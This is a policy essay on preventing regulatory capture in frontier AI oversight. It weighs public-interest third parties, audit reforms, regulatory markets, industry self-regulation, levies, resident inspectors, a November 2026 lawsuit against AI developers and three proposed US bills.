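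Publishing exit reports would let outsiders compare the advice different authorities gave. At present the public can read a report only if both the company and the authority agree, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to see it. Companies have a fair reason for caution, because a report could reveal trade secrets or an embarrassing failure they have since corrected. As a compromise, the draft rules would have let the authority publish key findings without confidential details. A stronger rule would require the authority's legal advice to be published in every case and let the company redact only technical secrets. Rivals and campaign groups could then see that an authority had accepted a five-point gap in the hiring tool, and dispute that decision before the advice spread.

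Another option is to separate the staff who advise companies from those who enforce the law, so that no official has to judge a case that depends on their own advice. The enforcement staff would start out knowing less about the product, but they could read the sandbox records. Separation works less well if both teams report to the same director, who may still want to avoid embarrassment. Small authorities may also not have enough specialists for two teams.

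Some governments have divided these roles between organisations. Latvia planned to put its sandbox under a national AI centre, and Lithuania chose its innovation agency and its communications regulator to run one together. Spain, by contrast, built its sandbox into AESIA, which also supervises AI. A separate agency avoids enforcing its own advice, but an agency whose main job is to promote innovation may be even more eager to please participants. Joint sandboxes, which the final rules encourage, could help small countries with this problem, because officials from a second member state would hear the same advice and have less reason to defend it later.

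## Public-interest groups as a third party in oversight

Most AI oversight involves only a regulator and a company, so if the regulator stops enforcing a rule, usually nobody else can enforce it. Tripartism also gives formal powers to a public-interest group, such as a trade union or consumer organisation.

### The powers of the third party

Ayres and Braithwaite would give the group three powers:

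- The group and all its members can see whatever the regulator can see.
- The group has a seat at the table when the regulator negotiates with the company.
- The group can sue or prosecute under the regulatory statute on the same terms as the regulator.

Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected safety representative accompanies the government inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the visit, and gets copies of the report and later letters. If the inspector lets a dangerous machine keep running, the representative can take the legal action the inspector could have taken. Most Australian states had introduced similar reforms by the early 1990s.

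In AI, a digital rights group might read the confidential report that a developer sends to the AI Office about a model. It would attend the meetings about any missing safeguards and could go to court if the AI Office accepted a poor fix. Ayres and Braithwaite expect lawsuits to be a last resort, but without the threat of one, the regulator and the developer could ignore the group. Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism for enforcing existing laws, and writing new rules would need a wider range of groups.

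### Restoring the threat of punishment

In the enforcement game between a firm and an agency, capture is harmful when the agency stops punishing evasion. A public-interest group that can sue restores the punishment.

Suppose a firm and an agency each get a payoff of 4 when they cooperate. The firm would get 5 if it evaded the rules and went unpunished. If it can make the agency lenient by spending 0.6 on lobbying, it comes out 0.4 ahead. Now suppose a public-interest group can also take the firm to court, and winning over the group costs another 0.6. The firm would have to spend 1.2 to gain 1, so it does better to comply.

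With N groups, the firm has to win over N + 1 bodies, because any one that still wants to punish can bring a case. If winning over each body costs L, the total is (N + 1)L, while the gain from evasion stays the same. Ayres and Braithwaite think these equations understate the effect because some activists cannot be bought. They ask what company would be foolish enough to try to bribe Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

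Each additional group increases the risk that a complying firm will be sued. If each of five groups independently had a 10% chance of suing such a firm, the chance of at least one lawsuit would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This is a reason to prefer the simplest version of tripartism, in which only one group holds the powers.

The calculation also assumes that the firm has to pay to influence each body separately. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 critique in the journal *Critical Review*, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle and varied influence of interest groups seriously enough, and concludes that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. The objection is strong in AI, where a developer that supplies university researchers with computing power may influence what both the regulator and the campaign group believe while paying only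 once. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that capture can come from a widespread belief that what is good for business is good for the country, without any lobbying. A third party is more useful against influence that a company has to buy person by person, for example through job offers or hospitality.

### Replacing a captured group

Companies can also capture the public-interest group. Another body appointed to watch it would need watching too, so Ayres and Braithwaite rely instead on contestability, an idea from the economics of markets. A company with no competitors may still keep its prices low if high prices would quickly attract one. Similarly, a group's leaders have a reason to stay honest if their members can vote them out or a rival group can take the group's seat.

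*Tripartism* gives an example from the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which Braithwaite headed in the early 1980s. The federation could afford to send representatives to only about 50 of the committees that wrote Australian standards. It turned down other invitations "for the time being" but asked for drafts and minutes. The standards body still had a reason to warn the federation about consumer issues, because the federation would probably find out anyway and cause political trouble. Few consumers read the representatives' reports, but enough did that the federation occasionally replaced a representative.

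The political scientist Ross Cheit, who studied safety standards, held that actual participation matters, not the theoretical possibility of it. Ayres and Braithwaite also admit that the mere threat of new entrants keeps few real markets competitive, and they cite several studies of US airline routes that found evidence against the theory that it does.

Contestability would be even harder to achieve in AI. A rival group is a credible threat only if it has people who understand frontier models, and few groups do. If the negotiations are secret, members also cannot tell whether their representative has become too lenient.

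### Objections and replies

One objection is that these groups have interests of their own. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this and do not think anyone can cleanly separate public from private interests. In their view, the group only has to be good at challenging the regulator and the firm. They suggest that car rental companies might be the best guardians of a law on car quality, and flour millers the best critics of a cosy deal that keeps wheat prices high.

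Companies that build products on a frontier model could be useful critics of its developer, because they have engineers and lose money if the model is unreliable. They would be much less useful against risks to other people, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, because they may profit from an early release.

Companies worry more that campaigners will be too aggressive. A union leader can win more votes by fighting and losing than by quietly compromising, and an environmental group may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding such groups makes this problem worse. Suppose a group has the payoffs of an uncaptured agency from the earlier game, with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, and thinks there is a 90% chance that a company is complying. Attacking the company is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 to the group, and restraint is worth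 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6. A group with full information and a permanent seat can play tit-for-tat, but an excluded group cannot because it does not know when the company is complying.

A group may also demand more than the law requires. Suppose the law requires 100 hours of testing and a developer offers 60. If the agency and the developer settle halfway between those figures, the result is 80. If a group then demands 140 and the final figure is halfway between its demand and the developer's offer, the result is 100. The group would have to demand more than 180 hours for the result to be further from the legal requirement than 80 is.

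Ayres and Braithwaite thought such extreme demands highly implausible. They are more plausible in AI, where some campaigners want to stop frontier development altogether. However, tripartism would only let a group enforce the statute, so a court should reject a demand for a halt unless the statute provided for one.

Somebody also has to choose the group, and a minister who wanted to avoid conflict could choose a docile one. *Tripartism* discusses a proposal by Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers that political parties should say in their election platforms which groups they would choose and on what terms. Ayres and Braithwaite would also deny these powers to any group that is not democratically run. That would be a problem in AI, where many of the nonprofits with the most technical expertise answer to donors and a board rather than to voting members.

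### Evidence from workplaces

*Tripartism* calls its argument "purely theoretical". The best field evidence comes from American workplaces, where the law gives workers a weaker version of the three powers. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, workers can request an inspection, and their representatives can accompany the inspector and take part in meetings and administrative proceedings, but only the government can impose a penalty.

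Weil (1991), in *Enforcing OSHA*, used enforcement records from 1985 to compare American manufacturing plants with and without unions. Unionised plants were more likely to be inspected and to have a workers' representative present at the inspection. Inspectors also found more violations there and imposed higher penalties. All of these differences were large. But workers may be more likely to form a union where the work is dangerous, and inspectors have good reason to visit dangerous plants whether or not they have a union.

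Sojourner and Yang dealt with this problem in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* by looking at close elections. They examined 31,052 workplaces that held votes on unionizing between 1985 and 2009. A workplace where the union barely won should be much like one where it barely lost, so later differences in enforcement are probably due to the union.

Narrow union victories led to more inspections, more recorded violations and higher penalties. An earlier version of the study put each increase at about 8% of a standard deviation. For inspections, that would be roughly 0.9 extra visits a year per 100 workplaces, compared with an average of about three. The effect on participation was much larger, with the share of inspections attended by a workers' representative rising by 27 percentage points.

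The comparison is good but not perfect. If neither side could influence which way a close vote went, the results of close elections should have formed a smooth pattern, but they did not. However, Sojourner and Yang found no differences between the two sets of workplaces before the elections. Only about half of the winning unions signed a first contract, so the study may understate the effect of an established union.

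More enforcement does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. Sojourner and Yang cite a 2018 study by Li, Rohlin and Singleton that also used close elections, had better accident data and found no effect on accident rates. Most other studies have not found a clear reduction in injuries either, possibly because unionised workers report a larger share of their injuries. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a third party makes a regulator more active, but does not yet show that people are safer as a result.

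Scholz's study of 34 states even found that labour involvement, measured by complaints per worker, made enforcement less effective at preventing injuries. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints, and that a right to complain is a very weak form of participation. A worker who gets only one chance to be heard has good reason to insist on the letter of the law.

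Weak public-interest groups may be a bigger problem than aggressive ones. Joseph Rees studied a programme in which joint committees of managers and workers took over much of the safety inspection at their sites. The committees quickly agreed on most problems, including some that no regulation covered. Going beyond the regulations mattered because the programme's designers estimated that enforcing them could prevent only 40% to 60% of the injuries that led to lost working time. But when the two sides disagreed, managers sometimes simply announced a decision and the workers gave in.

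Workers see the hazards at work every day, but a campaign group cannot watch a training run. The closest equivalent to a safety representative in AI would therefore be one of the developer's own staff, who would know where to look but might also own a lot of the company's stock.

### Insurance and utilities

American states also pay people to represent consumers before regulators. Schwarcz's *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* studies such schemes in insurance and starts from the same imbalance between companies and consumers as Stigler does. Texas, for example, has an Office of Public Insurance Counsel that argues for consumers when the state reviews insurance rates. The national association of state insurance regulators also pays for consumer representatives to attend its meetings.

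Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, list these schemes among strategies for preventing capture. They suspect that regulators already have more defences against capture than most critics realise, but say research on prevention is at an early stage. Representatives who attend meetings can give their views but cannot punish an insurer, so even a successful scheme of this kind would only partly test tripartism.

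Public advocates in utility regulation have stronger powers. Most American states have an office that represents customers when a commission sets the price of electricity or gas. These offices can generally demand documents from the utility, question its witnesses, join settlement talks and appeal the commission's decision. They do this in an industry with many trade secrets, which suggests that confidentiality alone is not a good reason to exclude a third party.

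However, a public advocate is usually a government office, and a governor or legislature can cut its budget or appoint a friendlier head. Utility prices are also easier to argue about than AI safety. An advocate who wins a rate case can show customers how much they saved, but one who persuades a developer to add a safeguard may never know whether it prevented anything.

### What groups can do about AI

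No current arrangement in AI gives a public-interest group all three powers.

| Arrangement | Information | Seat in negotiations | Power to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's advisory forum | No general right to see the AI Office's files | Advises on policy, not on individual cases | None |
| AI Act's scientific panel | Can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer | Advises the AI Office on enforcement | None |
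| AI Act's right to complain | None | None | None; the authority decides what to do |
| EU collective lawsuits | Through the court | Only in settling the lawsuit | For approved consumer organisations, over harm to consumers |
| California's SB 53 | Published documents | None | None; only the attorney general can seek penalties |
| Lawsuit of 12 November 2026 | Through the court, if the case goes ahead | Only in settling the lawsuit | Under a general business law, if the plaintiffs lost money or property |

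Article 67 of the AI Act creates an advisory forum, whose members come from industry, small companies, civil society and academia. The Commission appoints them and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum must meet at least twice a year and can write opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks for them. A campaign group on the forum could criticise the AI Office's general approach, but would not be present when officials discussed a particular model with its developer.

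The scientific panel comes closer to a third party in enforcement. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office may then investigate but does not have to. The panel's members must be independent of AI providers, which makes them useful when officials have missed a danger. They would be less useful against a captured AI Office, because the Commission chooses them and they cannot take a developer to court.

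Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who believes that somebody has broken the Act complain to the relevant national authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. EU data protection law is stronger, since people can go to court if an authority ignores their complaint. For general-purpose models, only companies that build on the model have a formal right to complain under Article 89. A campaign group can still write to the AI Office, but the Act does not give its letter the status of a formal complaint.

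Public-interest groups come closest to having a power to sue through a separate EU law, which lets approved consumer organisations enforce the AI Act through collective lawsuits. These organisations can ask a court to stop a practice that harms consumers as a group or, in some cases, to award compensation. This suits a misleading chatbot better than a model that might help someone attack a power grid, because the victims of the attack might never have used the model.

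### The November 2026 lawsuit

American campaigners have tried to gain a role in oversight through the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The groups allege five unlawful practices, including the development of AI systems that improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). None of the companies had filed a response by 13 November.

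The groups are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court made this easier for campaign groups in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to a threat to its mission as such a loss. The groups still have a weaker right to sue than the state attorney general, who does not have to show any loss and can seek financial penalties that private plaintiffs cannot.

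Public-interest groups also have much less information. The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draw on news reports, executives' public warnings and documents that Anthropic filed for its share offering. If the judge allows the case to proceed, the groups could demand internal records and question company staff under oath, and they might then learn more than CAISI can. The court could still order them to keep trade secrets confidential.

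The lawsuit differs from tripartism because the groups want a judge to decide a question that Congress has left open, rather than enforce a safety rule that a regulator has neglected. They have no federal safety statute to rely on. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect groups excluded from oversight to demand something as drastic as a halt. But the groups may also demand it because they sincerely believe that the companies are endangering humanity, and they might do so even if they had a role in oversight.

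State governments can also act as guardians. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida may not have caused the pause, which also followed a summer of security incidents. But a company that has won over federal officials would still have to deal with many state attorneys general, who answer to different voters.

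### Secrecy and expertise

Some information about AI is too dangerous to share with every member of a campaign group. A report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals. Developers also have legitimate trade secrets, although they can exaggerate how much needs to be kept secret.

A government could give confidential documents to a few vetted representatives. US trade policy shows that this is possible, but also that the government can favor industry when it chooses them. In *Trade negotiations need more public input*, PIRG, an American consumer group, counted more than 600 industry advisers with access to classified negotiating texts and almost none from consumer groups. The Intercept (2015) reported that industry's committees were also exempt from a requirement to balance their membership with public-interest groups.

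Confidentiality also weakens contestability. The trade advisers had to sign non-disclosure agreements. A campaign group's representative who signed one would be unable to tell the group's members why a deal was too weak, so they would have to trust the representative's judgement, as readers of a heavily redacted METR report have to trust METR's. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing the outcome of each negotiation and the representative's objections, leaving out only the technical details.

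Secrecy does less damage to the power to sue, because judges can read confidential evidence in private. But a group needs some evidence to bring a case, and it may not know that a secret document exists.

The cost of expertise limits all three powers. A group without specialists could receive complete test results and miss that the developer had allowed only one attempt per task. In negotiations, it could not tell whether a safeguard was really impractical. In court, it would need expert witnesses, and many of the people best qualified to testify work for developers or hope to. At $250,000 each, six specialists would cost $1.5 million a year, before paying for lawyers or computing power.

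### Who could pay

Ayres and Braithwaite want the state to fund public-interest groups to hire their own experts. Direct grants are simple, but a government can withdraw them from a group that embarrasses it. *Tripartism* describes an alternative from the political scientist Philippe Schmitter, in which every citizen receives a voucher to give to a group. The group exchanges the voucher for public money, and the state could give formal powers to the groups that collected the most. Vouchers would make it hard for a minister to punish a critic, but the most popular group might not be the one that understands AI best.

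Foundations already pay for much of the independent work on AI, and they do not need a new law to do so. But a group that relied on donors with investments in developers could face the same questions about its independence as METR.

California uses another model in utility regulation. A group that makes a substantial contribution to a decision by the state's utilities commission can recover its reasonable costs from the utility, including fees for lawyers and experts. The commission decides how much the group receives, so the utility cannot reward friendly groups or withhold money from hostile ones. An AI law could make developers pay in the same way. But a group would have to fund its participation before knowing whether it would get any of the money back, and a captured commission could decide that its critics had contributed nothing useful.

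A law could also let groups keep part of any penalty they win. The US False Claims Act does this for people who sue contractors on the government's behalf, and *Tripartism* notes that reviving the law led to a rush of cases, mostly against defence contractors. The incentive depends on the size of the fine. A quarter of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would be $250,000, the cost of one specialist for a year. A quarter of an EU fine of 3% of worldwide turnover could fund a large organisation, but it would also tempt groups to pursue the richest developers before the most dangerous ones.

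## Proposals to reduce the weaknesses

Tripartism would add an enforcer, but developers would still choose their auditors and hold most of the information. Other proposals would change this directly, by reforming private oversight or by giving public agencies the money and legal powers to do more of the checking themselves.

### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

In the reform closest to the Gujarat trial, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would use the fund to hire an auditor for each developer. Raji and colleagues see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay it. They warn that if a company picks and pays its auditor and also decides what the auditor examines, the audit may in practice be no different from the company auditing itself. Two vendors of hiring software came close to this. Pymetrics helped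 frame the questions its auditors asked, and HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report.

The Gujarat trial is good evidence that such a package can make auditors more honest, but AI has far fewer auditors to assign. Suppose only five organisations can audit a frontier developer, and three are excluded because they worked for it in the past year. A lottery between the other two would add little randomness, and neither may know much about the risk being audited. Officials could match auditors to developers by expertise instead, but developers would then have a reason to lobby those officials for an auditor they like.

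A developer may also tell an assigned auditor less than it would tell one it hired, so assigned auditors need a legal right of access. Payments into the fund must be compulsory too, because a developer that can stop paying has much the same leverage over a pool as over a single auditor.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. They would also require auditors and developers to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement, so that a developer could not shop around for an auditor willing to accept weaker terms. Standard terms would be much easier to introduce than a pooled fund, and they would have prevented OpenAI from agreeing different publication rules with each of its assessors.

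### Rotation and bans on other services

Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can stay with one client, so the auditor has less future business to protect. US law already makes accounting firms rotate the partner who leads a company's audit. One study cited by Raji and colleagues found few benefits from partner rotation, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change, perhaps because a new partner notices more errors.

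A drawback of rotating auditors is that each new one has to learn about the client from scratch. Rotating only the person in charge would lose less knowledge, but would do little about the auditing organisation's desire to keep the contract.

The evidence for banning auditors from selling other services is stronger. Financial auditors did worse audits for clients that seemed willing to buy something else from them later, and pay consultants, when they offered additional services, recommended higher salaries for chief executives. Raji and colleagues also cite a study in which the chance to sell other services made no difference to the quality of expert reports on takeovers, so the effect may depend on the kind of work.

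Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. A ban on both helping and auditing the same AI developer would force Goodfire to choose one role. Some organisations would choose the better-paid work, leaving fewer auditors. A ban also would not remove every conflict of interest, because Accenture could stop selling to Anthropic and still profit from public confidence in AI.

### An oversight board for AI auditors

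With an oversight board, developers could still hire auditors, but the board would inspect the auditors' work. Raji and colleagues would make the board part of a public agency or a separate public-interest institution. The board would define the scope and standards of AI audits, discipline auditors, and decide whether to require auditor rotation or ban auditors from providing other services. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on the non-profit's standards, but the non-profit could change its methods as fast as the industry changes.

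Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) seem to have improved financial audits, but a similar board for AI would have less to enforce at first. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework calls for severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these measures depend on methods that do not yet exist.

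Writing the missing standards would create a new opening for influence, because the people best able to write them work for developers or for the auditors that the board would inspect. Established auditors could also favour accreditation rules that newcomers struggle to meet. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, among others, should fund independent studies of audit quality, but developers would then help pay for checks on their own auditors.

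The proposal to make audit conclusions expire has fewer drawbacks. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their conclusions, which would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. For example, if a developer gave a model new tools after an audit, the developer could no longer cite the old result. Boeing expanded its MCAS software after regulators had formed their view of it, and an expiry rule would address that problem if somebody told the auditor about the change.

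### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private companies regulate AI developers. In their system of regulatory markets, the government sets the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Each developer must buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the required results.

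Having private regulators oversee AI developers is meant to address the government's lack of expertise, since a private regulator can pay what the industry pays. But developers would choose their regulator, much as New York drivers choose the garage that inspects their car, and competition made those garages more lenient. To prevent this leniency, the government has to notice bad results, and the worst results in AI may be rare. If a lax regulator let through a 1% chance of disaster each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of no disaster in ten years.

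In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled the incentives of private regulators as an evolutionary game, in which players gradually copy the most successful strategies. Paying these regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails when companies learn to be safe only under a vigilant regulator, because that regulator then has nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

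An example with invented figures shows why this works and when it stops working. Suppose the payment is 10, vigilance costs the regulator 3, and a careless regulator catches 20% of unsafe developers. Developers are safe only when the regulator is vigilant.

| How the government pays | Vigilant regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each catch | −3 | 2 |
| Payment unless the regulator missed something; government discovers every miss | 7 | 2 |
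| The same, but government discovers a quarter of misses | 7 | 8 |

In this example, private regulators do better by being vigilant only if the government catches more than 37.5% of what careless regulators miss. Regulatory markets therefore reduce the government's need for expertise but do not remove it. A government that cannot check a developer's model will also struggle to check the private regulator that approved it.

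### Certificates in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a milder version that developers can opt into. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify participating developers, and certification would protect those developers from liability when customers misuse their models.

Immunity from lawsuits over customers' misuse gives developers a reason to join the certification scheme voluntarily, and government oversight of the certifiers is meant to keep them strict. But the immunity also stops people harmed by that misuse from suing the developer, which removes a check that does not depend on any regulator. If a certifier became lenient, those people would lose the protection of strict certification too. A safer scheme would cancel a developer's immunity if a court found that the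 developer had misled the certifier or that the certifier had ignored evidence of danger.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan. The state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in some lawsuits over injury or damage. The verification scheme California is about to start also relies on designated organisations.

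### A self-regulatory body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that American brokers fund and belong to. It writes rules for them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas proposed an AI equivalent in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in its own framework in June, as Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body on the same model, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

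The Trump administration was also considering a self-regulatory body for AI. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Treasury secretary had helped develop a plan to place one under the SEC. Although the SEC's remit is securities, it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

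Defenders of self-regulation say it offers better pay and faster action. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* notes that industry money would let the body pay market wages, free of government salary limits. *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that self-regulation will become a main form of American AI governance anyway, because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge agencies' rules and penalties.

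Finance also offers a warning about self-regulation. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' profit margins wide. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the dealers' self-regulator, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to enforce its rules and that the dealers had too much influence over it. SEC supervision eventually led to a reform, but only after outsiders had spotted the pattern in public price data, and frontier AI has no equivalent data.

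The small number of developers makes the problem worse. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can discipline one without losing much of its income or upsetting most of its members. If six frontier developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, every serious case would involve a company that paid a sixth of the budget. Developers could also use the body to agree on a joint offer to the government, which Scholz identified as a way for a small industry to get weaker enforcement.

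Some opponents of self-regulation in finance dislike regulation in general. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the newspaper previously published a case for abolishing financial self-regulatory bodies as opaque and unaccountable, but argues for one in AI because federal rulemaking is too slow.

### Money and staff for public regulators

Governments could instead build their own testing capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, government testing could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors.

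An industry levy could fund AI oversight. A levy of 0.01% of turnover would raise about €30 million a year from Alphabet alone, nearly two-thirds of the AI Office's 2025 budget. It would protect the regulator from budget cuts and could fund salaries above the normal government scale, as American bank regulators already do. Higher pay would not match OpenAI's stock awards, but it would help to keep people who like public service but cannot afford to stay on a normal government salary.

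Levies can also make a regulator dependent on the companies it supervises. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, paid 12% to 15% of the fees that funded its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation found that the office had documented serious problems at the bank for years but done little about them before the bank failed in 2008. Savings banks could also switch to another supervisor and take their fees with them. An AI levy would be safer if the law fixed the rate, every developer had to pay, and none could choose its regulator.

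Conditions attached to funding can matter as much as its source. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration fees that fund more reviewers, in return for faster reviews. But a 2008 study led by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that drugs approved just before the agency's deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed some of the data. A levy that came with a promise to clear models within 30 days could put AI testers under similar deadline pressure.

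Cooling-off periods address the revolving door by making officials wait before joining a company they have overseen. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to wait both before joining a developer they have audited and before auditing a developer they have worked for. A wait for people leaving developers would have slowed the recruitment that built the British institute's technical team. Oversight bodies would lose less expertise by making departing staff wait a year and barring new hires from handling a former employer's case than by banning hiring from developers altogether.

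Another option is to give oversight of AI to an agency that covers several industries, so that no single industry dominates it. The Interstate Commerce Commission is a discouraging precedent. After Congress added trucking to its railway duties in 1935, the commission restricted entry into trucking as well. The divisions of a broad agency would also have to compete with each other for the few specialists who understand frontier models.

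### Access rights and resident inspectors

Funding is of limited use to a regulator if developers can refuse it access to information. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other industries gave auditors some access to confidential information. The EU's AI Office now has strong access rights, but CAISI and the British institute have none.

How officials use access also matters. Patients at 205 English hospitals rated them as cleaner during inspection periods. Another study that Raji and colleagues cite found that unannounced visits gave better information about care in nursing homes, although announced visits could be better at identifying organisational problems. When the accounting firm PwC monitored factories, it missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. A developer that knows which model an official will test,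 and when, has similar opportunities to prepare.

Resident inspectors work at a company permanently, which makes it harder for the company to prepare for a visit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Placing six inspectors at each of six frontier developers would require 36 people. At $250,000 each, they would cost $9 million a year, almost all of CAISI's present budget.

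The best-known risk is that inspectors come to identify with the company. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Staff told him that colleagues stationed at banks had become too deferential, and one reported seeing signs of capture within weeks. The nuclear regulator moves its inspectors to another site after at most seven years. AI inspectors could probably move sooner, since there are few companies and their systems change so fast that old knowledge loses much of its value.

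Better public testing is no reason to exclude independent researchers, because public testers can also overlook problems without industry influence. Raji and colleagues describe how the US government's regular test of facial recognition went many years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after outside researchers exposed such differences, and then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

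### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would turn some of these ideas into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
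|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | No advance approval; emergency orders | The government must approve it first | The commerce secretary can block it |
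| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Set through a licensing regime | Set by the government |

None of these bills is law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a system of licensed verifiers might work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new under secretary would license the verifiers. Each developer with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

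These access rights go well beyond what OpenAI gives its assessors. But the developer would still hire the verifier, so a verifier that made such a report could lose a very large client. Congress's audit office would publish a yearly assessment of the verifiers' independence, which would give useful early warning but carry no penalty. The verifier would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a standard loose enough for a friendly verifier to approve almost anything. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the July bill did little to establish the office that would license verifiers.

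Schiff, who had called in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, would go further and require approval before release. Delay hurts a developer that can't release without a licence, so the developer has a reason to give the regulator information. Licensing is also the design most likely to keep out new companies if established ones gain influence over the licence conditions.

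The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that has government staff test the models, which avoids the problem of verifiers pleasing their clients. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so the courts would remain a separate check. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.

The draft therefore needs more public capacity than the other proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a rule that makes release depend on government testing is binding only to the extent that CAISI can run the tests. Hashim and colleagues see delay as the draft's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most measures would start after 18 months, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the bill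 in January 2027.

### A stronger regulator as a bigger prize

Critics of such laws object that a regulator with more power is more worth capturing. A developer gains little from influencing an agency that can only publish advice, but an agency that issues licences can hold up the developer's competitors. A government can also misuse these powers, for example by delaying a licence for a company that had criticised it and citing safety as the reason. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually took control of financial self-regulators and used informal pressure to shape their conduct.

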